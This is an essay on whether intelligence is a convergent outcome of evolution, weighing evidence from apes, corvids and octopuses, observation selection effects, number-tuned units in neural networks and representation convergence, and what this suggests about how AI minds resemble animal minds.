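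The most influential proposal is the social brain hypothesis, which holds that large brains evolved mainly to manage relationships within a group. Primates with a larger neocortex tend to live in larger groups. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that social pressure might be unusually strong because an animal's rivals can also get cleverer, and it then has to keep up with them. In a fixed environment, an animal that already understands its surroundings fairly well gains little from understanding them better. Apes, corvids, dolphins and elephants all lead social lives, as the hypothesis predicts.

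The foraging explanation fits apes and corvids about as well as the social one. Emery and Clayton cited both pressures for both groups, so we can't choose between the explanations by comparing the two groups. Klotz also cites a finding that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates, which would make sense if a large brain helps with unexpected problems of any kind, social or not.

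Cephalopods are a better test because most of them live alone. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* compared octopus, squid and cuttlefish species, 79 in all according to LSE's *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026). Species in shallow water and on or near the seafloor tended to have larger brains than species in deep or open water. Measures of social life had no link to brain size. The researchers had predicted this from a mathematical model originally built to explain human brains. In the model, solitary animals can also evolve large brains if their surroundings are rich and complex enough to make learning worthwhile.

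This is good evidence that group life is not necessary for a large brain, but weaker evidence about what is necessary. The researchers say their findings are not causal, and a shallow seafloor offers more calories as well as harder problems, so animals there may just have enough energy to support larger brains. And since most cephalopods are solitary, their social lives may vary too little for a link with brain size to show up. In any case, the study measured brains, not intelligence.

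If there are two routes to a large brain, more lineages could evolve one, which supports the case for an attractor but also makes it harder to test. The physics of water explains both why dolphins are streamlined and why mussels needn't be. If group life explains the large brains of apes and life on the seafloor explains those of octopuses, we still need to explain why so many other animals that live in groups or on the seafloor have small brains.

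Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs (2014) point out in *Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills* that flexible animals are also hard to match to any particular selection pressure. Ravens live in deserts, in the Himalayas and in large cities. A biologist who sees them cope well in one of these places may conclude that they evolved to do so, when in fact they learned to.

### How separate were the starts?

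Osvath and colleagues also argue that the difference between convergent and parallel evolution matters a good deal. If complex cognition evolves convergently, from different structures whenever the selection pressure is right, the basin is large. If it evolves in parallel, only in animals that already have certain structures, the basin is small, and much of the explanation lies in how those structures arose. They criticise most accounts of cognitive evolution for discussing only selection pressure.

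By this standard, crows and apes are a case of parallel evolution, and dolphins and apes even more so. Further examples of clever birds and mammals are weaker evidence that evolution tends towards general intelligence than they seem. Parrots and corvids, for instance, last shared an ancestor about 96 million years ago by Osvath and colleagues' figures, almost exactly as long ago as dolphins and apes. We can count all of these as separate origins of intelligence, but they arose within a group that may have been unusually well equipped to evolve it.

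Octopuses are the main evidence that intelligence can evolve from a wider range of starting points, but they are not a completely independent case. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare intelligence with eyes. Eyes evolved in many lineages and differ greatly in structure, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Similarly, some obscure feature of the worm-like ancestor of octopuses and humans might have made intelligence possible in both. If so, intelligence in both lineages would depend on the same piece of luck.

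Kulveit and Hadshar argue that every case of convergence depends on an earlier condition. Sharks and dolphins, for example, converged partly because both are vertebrates. Nobody yet knows the equivalent condition for intelligence. It might be a pallium, a nervous system of any kind, or something we haven't thought of.

### Would it happen again?

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has made the best-known case that evolution is predictable. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected a great many examples of convergence, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, and argued that few designs work and that evolution repeatedly produces them. He concluded that something like human intelligence was nearly inevitable on a planet like ours, although such planets may be rare.

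He was arguing against Stephen Jay Gould, who had drawn the opposite lesson from the Burgess Shale, a bed of Cambrian fossils that Conway Morris had helped to describe. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. The survival of some Burgess animals and not others looked to him like a lottery. On another run, our own early relatives might have died out. Gould thought anything like human intelligence was very unlikely to have evolved in their place, since it had arisen only once, in one small branch of the primates.

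The astronomer Charles Lineweaver develops the same objection by treating isolated land masses as separate trials of evolution. Australia, Madagascar and South America were each largely isolated for tens of millions of years, and none produced a species with human-like intelligence. Lineweaver also suggests that we see a trend towards large brains because we have large brains ourselves, just as an elephant that ranked animals by nose length could find a trend towards trunks.

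Conway Morris and his critics, Gould and Lineweaver, are to some extent arguing about different things. Conway Morris's convergences are good evidence that evolution can repeat a complicated design, and the complex cognition of crows and dolphins may well be another example. Gould and Lineweaver are right that there is no second example of human-like intelligence. It would take a further argument to show that cognition like that of crows and dolphins tends to lead to human-like intelligence, and the many independent origins of eyes don't show this.

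Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, finds it puzzling that human-like intelligence evolved only once, when flight and the return of land animals to water each evolved several times despite requiring drastic changes to the body. The human brain, by comparison, is more or less an enlarged primate brain, produced largely by extending the fast growth of the fetal brain into infancy. Arold proposes that human-like intelligence is rare because it usually brings no net benefit, partly because the accompanying emotional and social complexity can do harm. If this speculative proposal is right, evolution does not tend towards human-like intelligence even in lineages that could reach it.

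A fair count must also include the lineages that never evolved towards general intelligence. Klotz lists several long-lasting ones, including horseshoe crabs (over 450 million years), sharks (over 400 million) and crocodilians (about 250 million). The comparison with *Homo sapiens*, at roughly 300,000 years, is unfair because it sets whole groups of species against a single one. The list still shows that a lineage can do very well without evolving towards intelligence. Nautiloids, at about 500 million years, are the most interesting entry because they are cephalopods like the octopus and so began with many of the same traits.

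### What our own existence cannot show

Human intelligence evolved on Earth, the one planet we have examined closely, but this alone is poor evidence of how hard such intelligence is to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom, who examined the use of human evolution to predict artificial intelligence, point out that everyone who is around to ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This would be true whether intelligence like ours evolved on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. The resulting bias is called an observation selection effect.

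Other traits don't have this problem. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* uses sonar as a comparison. Bats and dolphins use echoes to find their way, but we could have evolved and asked our questions on a planet without them. If we were undecided between echolocation existing on 1% of planets where beings like us evolve and on all of them, finding it on Earth should multiply our odds in favor of the second possibility by 100.

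Intelligent animals outside our own ancestry are like sonar in this respect, so crows and octopuses can provide evidence that humans can't. Other apes are much less useful because we probably inherited much of our intelligence from ancestors we share with them.

This reasoning relies on the self-sampling assumption, which says that you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers in some relevant group. A rival, the self-indication assumption, adds that your existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people would be after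 tails. Under the self-indication assumption, the two are equally likely, because ten people would be in those rooms either way.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be far more observers like us. But it does so almost regardless of what biologists find. Another strange consequence is that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it. I would not want to settle a question about crows and octopuses this way, and Shulman and Bostrom also examine the biological evidence without the assumption.

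### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that ten lineages outside our own ancestry had a similar opportunity, and three of them reached the level of crows. On one hypothesis each lineage had a 0.1 chance of doing so, and on the other a 0.001 chance. There are 120 ways to choose which three of the ten succeed, so the probabilities of this result are:

- 120 × 0.1³ × 0.9⁷, or about 0.057
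- 120 × 0.001³ × 0.999⁷, or about 0.00000012

The first is about 480,000 times the second. Someone who initially thought the 0.001 hypothesis was a thousand times more likely would end up favouring the 0.1 hypothesis by about 480 to 1.

The calculation assumes that the lineages are independent. If one lucky inheritance made all three successes possible, they should count as one success, and the ratio falls from 480,000 to about 48.

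The ratio also depends on how we count the failures. With three successes in 100 lineages it is only about 40 to 1, and with three in 1,000 the evidence overwhelmingly favours the 0.001 hypothesis. Biologists have no agreed way to decide which lineages had a similar opportunity, so the ratio could be almost anything. But even if the probability is 0.001 per lineage, a planet with 1,000 such lineages would have a 63% chance of producing at least one as clever as a crow. Intelligence of that kind could therefore be common on planets like ours without being an attractor like the shark's shape.

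None of this applies to the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence, which no lineage in the illustration takes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that octopus or corvid brains might work in ways that are hard to build on, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess but be useless for anything else. They also note that the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following, so each civilisation would find itself alone even if the step were fairly easy. That could explain why we have no rivals now, but not why none evolved in Australia in the tens of millions of years before people arrived.

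The speed of human evolution is also weak evidence that intelligence was likely to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error and we hear only from those who succeed. Those people will have opened every lock in well under an hour, even one that would normally take a million years. The time left over at the end is more informative, because it tends to be about as long as the gaps between the hard locks. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left, which suggests that our evolution involved no more than about seven very improbable steps. On this model, at most one of them is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, but one would be enough to make human-like intelligence extremely rare.

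## What does this imply about how AI minds resemble animal minds?

If several lineages evolve the same trait independently, whatever led to it may be general enough to act on machines too. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine alien scientists who have 3D models of our animals and some of their evolutionary history, but know nothing of our physics. The aliens could work out a good deal about how water behaves from the body shape that sharks and dolphins share. We are in a similar position with intelligence, because we lack a theory of it but can study the animals that evolved it.

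Kulveit and Hadshar suggest looking for traits that recur in biology, culture and technology, because the more varied the systems that share a trait, the more likely AI is to acquire it. For example, many-celled bodies evolved separately at least 11 times, and human economies also grew more powerful by dividing up work. Groups of AI systems might therefore combine into larger systems with specialised parts. They acknowledge that biology is very different from AI, but argue that evolution has explored ways to control movement and process information, which machines must do too.

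Kulveit and Hadshar caution that a selection pressure only acts on systems inside its basin, and that it is hard to tell where a basin ends, so AI may lie outside it. For example, most animals don't pursue goals very consistently, and they guess that this is because the necessary thinking takes too much energy. A data centre has far more energy available than a mouse, so that pressure may not apply to AI. They also warn that AI safety researchers may be wrong to assume that advanced systems will converge on traits such as seeking power.

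The proviso matters most for their suggestion that competition between social animals drives intelligence. Their list of intelligent animals omits octopuses, which are mostly solitary and so suggest that social competition is at best one route to intelligence among several. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe a broader contest in which any organism that gets faster or stronger forces its neighbours to improve. This contest includes octopuses, which are both predators and prey, but it also includes nearly all the animals that never became intelligent.

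Neither version describes how a language model learns. The model learns to predict text, and since people with beliefs and aims wrote the text, modelling their minds probably helps. But the writers don't get cleverer to outwit the model, so there is no arms race. AI companies do compete, but through their engineers. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 design features that research groups invented separately three to five times each. Engineers chose these features and could read one another's papers, so the repetition is weaker evidence of convergence than it would be in animals.

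### One skill at three levels

Two systems can resemble each other in behaviour (they give the same answers and make the same mistakes), in computation (they reach the answers in the same way) or in physical mechanism (the same kinds of parts carry out the computation). Judging the number of things at a glance is a good example because researchers have studied it at all three levels.

Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, compared people, macaques and carrion crows on almost identical tests. Each subject saw some dots, waited briefly, and had to respond when the same number appeared again. The dots appeared too briefly for people to count the larger numbers. All three species made more mistakes when two numbers were close together, and needed a bigger gap to tell large numbers apart.

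People, macaques and crows share a pattern of errors when judging numbers, but they are not equally accurate. The Weber fraction measures how far apart two numbers must be, relative to their size, for an observer to tell them apart. At 0.5, an observer can just tell 10 dots from about 15. For numbers from 4 to 30, people and macaques both averaged 0.55 and crows averaged 1.42, though the crows' test used more widely spaced numbers and so required less precision.

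Recordings from single neurons provide evidence about computation. In *Neurons in the Endbrain of Numerically Naive Crows Spontaneously Encode Visual Numerosity* (2018), Wagener, Loconsole and colleagues trained two crows to match dots by colour, never by number. When all the dots were black, the birds scored 52%, about chance, so they had not learned a number rule. Yet 48 of the 403 neurons recorded were tuned to number, each firing most for one number and less for nearby numbers. Monkeys without number training have similar neurons in similar proportions.

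A year later, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported the same thing in an image-recognition network. They trained the network to sort about 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories, then showed it 336 pictures of dots. Of the 37,632 units in its final layer (a unit is a simple element that computes one value from its inputs), 3,601 were tuned to number. A small second network that used only these units correctly judged whether two pictures had the same number of dots 81% of the time, and its errors followed the same pattern as animals' errors.

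This seemed to show that two kinds of brain and a neural network had reached the same solution. But *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) then tested the same network design with random settings and no training.

| System (none trained on number) | Share of neurons or units tuned to number |
|---|---|
| Monkey, parietal cortex | 13% |
| Monkey, prefrontal cortex | 14% |
| Crow, pallium | 12% |
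| Network trained on photographs | 9.6% |
| Network with random settings | 12.8% |

Training cannot have led a network to a number sense if the number-tuned units existed before training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found such units in an untrained network of a different design, in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*. Nasr and Nieder themselves later accepted, in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, that these units need no training.

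Zhang and Wu denied that the network trained on photographs had any number sense. Nasr and colleagues had tested it with seven pictures for each combination of number and dot style. With 20, only about 2% of units still counted as tuned to number, and with 80 none did. However, a unit counted only if it responded to number and showed no significant effect of dot style. Using more pictures makes tiny effects of style detectable, which disqualifies more units. Even so, about 60% of units still passed the test in a network that Zhang and Wu trained specifically on number, so the photograph network's units probably respond to number mixed with other things. Wagener and colleagues used a similar criterion for their crow neurons, some of which might also fail with more data.

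The latest study suggests that training helps neural networks distinguish number from proportion. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that untrained and trained versions of a network were almost equally good at picking the larger number of dots (84.5% and 85.4%). They then tested whether the networks could pick the picture with the larger proportion of white dots when the other picture had more white dots in total. The untrained network was right 49.9% of the time, which is about chance, and the trained one 60.6%. In all 12 network designs tested, training on photographs made the internal signals for number and proportion more distinct. Children also get better at separating the two as they grow up.

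So any layered visual system may need little else to develop number tuning. If so, finding it in both crows and monkeys is weaker evidence of a tendency towards intelligence than it first seemed. The network's designers took its layered layout from research on the visual cortex of mammals, so it isn't an independent case either. It is also uncertain how much the tuned neurons contribute to an animal's judgement. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found monkey neurons that signal number by a graded response instead of a preferred number. The review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* reports that switching off parts of the monkey's parietal cortex impairs judgements of colour as well as number.

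Crows and monkeys have similar physical mechanisms because both inherited neurons, even if many of their circuits arose separately. An artificial neural network has no biological neurons. Its units are values that a chip calculates, and a person could in principle calculate them with pencil and paper.

### Why language models are a poor test

Language models behave far more like people than image-recognition networks do, but they learned from text that people wrote. Spiro compared forecasts by three language models on 568 questions and found that their errors were highly correlated (r = 0.77). The models also forecast too high or too low on the same topics as human forecasters did before ChatGPT was available. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

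Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, argues that a chatbot plays the part of a human character. People learn language by interacting with other people in a shared world, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word. The model's behaviour is human-like on the surface, but Shanahan considers what produces it "radically exotic", compared with the only moderately exotic octopus.

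There are good replies to the claim that AI systems merely copy. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, point out that human achievement also depends on written language, which lets people build on knowledge they could never have worked out alone. Shanahan concedes that the distinction between playing a role and actually doing what the role involves becomes less clear once a system can act, because an agent that plays an assistant sends real emails. A model that proves a previously unproved theorem also cannot have copied the proof.

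These replies show that an ability learned from people can be real, but not that it arose independently. When a language model reasons like a person, the likeness is closer to a family resemblance than to the likeness between a shark and a dolphin, which evolved similar body shapes independently.

A cleaner test would need systems that had never learned from human text, from pictures labelled by people, or from rewards for seeming human. Their designers would have to avoid copying the layout of a brain and decide in advance what would count as complex cognition. They would also need many separate runs and a comparison with untrained systems, because a result can be misleading without that comparison, as with the number units. If half the runs placed systems among rivals that also learn, and half placed them alone in a rich world, the experiment would also test the social explanation of intelligence.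 People would still choose the world and the tasks, so the systems would not develop as independently as octopuses did.

### Do networks and brains come to represent the world alike?

A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. They suggested this happens because the networks are all approaching the same accurate model of the world. If so, that model would be an attractor for representations.

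To test this, researchers give two networks the same items, such as pictures and their captions, and compare how the networks represent them. A global measure compares the pattern of similarities among all the items. A local measure counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours in one network are also its nearest neighbours in the other.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that network size alone can raise similarity scores. When a network represents each of n items as a list of d numbers, the global similarity expected by chance grows roughly as d/n, so networks with longer lists look more alike even if they have nothing in common. For a local measure that uses k neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1), because a random choice of k from the other n − 1 items includes any particular one with that probability. With 10 neighbours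 and 1,001 items, the chance level is 1% for a network of any size.

Deeper networks are also more likely to match by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then measuring how much similarity still appeared. After the correction, the global convergence largely disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between items did not match. For example, a picture network and a text network might both place crows near ravens, but at different distances.

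*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that even genuine agreement would fit the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures without converging on reality itself. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose instead that two systems represent things alike where their senses, goals and experience overlap, and differ systematically where they don't. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet but not red, and more brainpower would not give them a human view of a flower.

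If there is one best representation, the remaining differences between networks and brains should be errors that shrink as systems improve. Bosch and colleagues reply that better performance does not always bring a network closer to the brain, and that many vision networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Their account fits these results better. In it, as in the idea of a basin, systems converge only if they start under similar conditions.

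Some neural networks partly match brains. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 vision models and found that those with more widely shared features better predicted neural activity in macaques and people's judgements of images. But people and macaques are close relatives, and vision models often learn from photographs that people took and labelled, so a match with an octopus would be stronger evidence of convergence. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) lined up different people's brain responses to pictures without being told which responses went together. The result is striking, but members of one species inherit most of what they share, so it provides little evidence about convergence between brains and machines.

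### A different mix of abilities

AI systems now prove major theorems, but they are less reliable at controlling a body. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid, the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, according to *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026).

No animal has a language model's mix of abilities. Animals moved competently for hundreds of millions of years before any of them did mathematics, and a raven that can land on a perch and pull up meat hanging from a string cannot prove a theorem. Still, a language model needs some generality to control a body at all.

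Pothos and Widdows attributed the limits of chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. Engineers can now connect a language model to a body, but an animal has a deeper relationship with its body. Pezzulo and Levin describe tadpoles with an eye transplanted onto the tail. Evolution did not prepare the tadpoles for this, and the eye connects to the spinal cord instead of the brain, but they can still use it to see and learn. Pezzulo and Levin think living things are so flexible partly because their parts keep changing, and they want engineers to build machines with this kind of flexibility.

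### Could a machine feel anything?

None of these comparisons shows whether a machine feels anything. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, Godfrey-Smith mostly considers the possibility that the physical make-up of a nervous system matters a great deal to feeling but much less to intelligence. If so, a computer could be highly intelligent and feel nothing.

In his talk *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) conjectures that felt experience depends on combining two kinds of brain activity, a combination which he thinks computers lack. Neurons signal to one another across particular connections, and brains also have rhythms of electrical activity that spread over large areas. In one experiment, researchers showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. The fly's brain rhythm synchronized with the object it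 was attending to, and when the researchers used a reward circuit to make the smaller object more interesting, the rhythm synchronized with that one. Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial system could be conscious, but it would need fairly brain-like hardware, and simulating the rhythms in software would not be enough.

Functionalists reply that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Suppose surgeons replaced your neurons one by one with artificial parts that did the same job. You would go on talking as usual, and it would be odd if your experience faded meanwhile. Godfrey-Smith answers that no artificial part would do exactly the same job. Small differences, such as a millisecond's delay, would add up, and experience might change with them. The philosopher David Chalmers counters that brains are noisy anyway, so a replacement only has to stay within the brain's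 own variation. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change as they work, so the effects of small differences would compound over time.

Godfrey-Smith's answer weakens the replacement argument, but he admits it does not show that biology matters. The fly experiments link brain rhythms to attention but do not show that experience requires them. The philosopher Ned Block has asked why flickering electric lights don't disturb our experience more if these rhythms are so important, and Godfrey-Smith has no answer yet. If he is right that biology matters, a fly with about 200,000 neurons is a better candidate for felt experience than a language model that can prove theorems.
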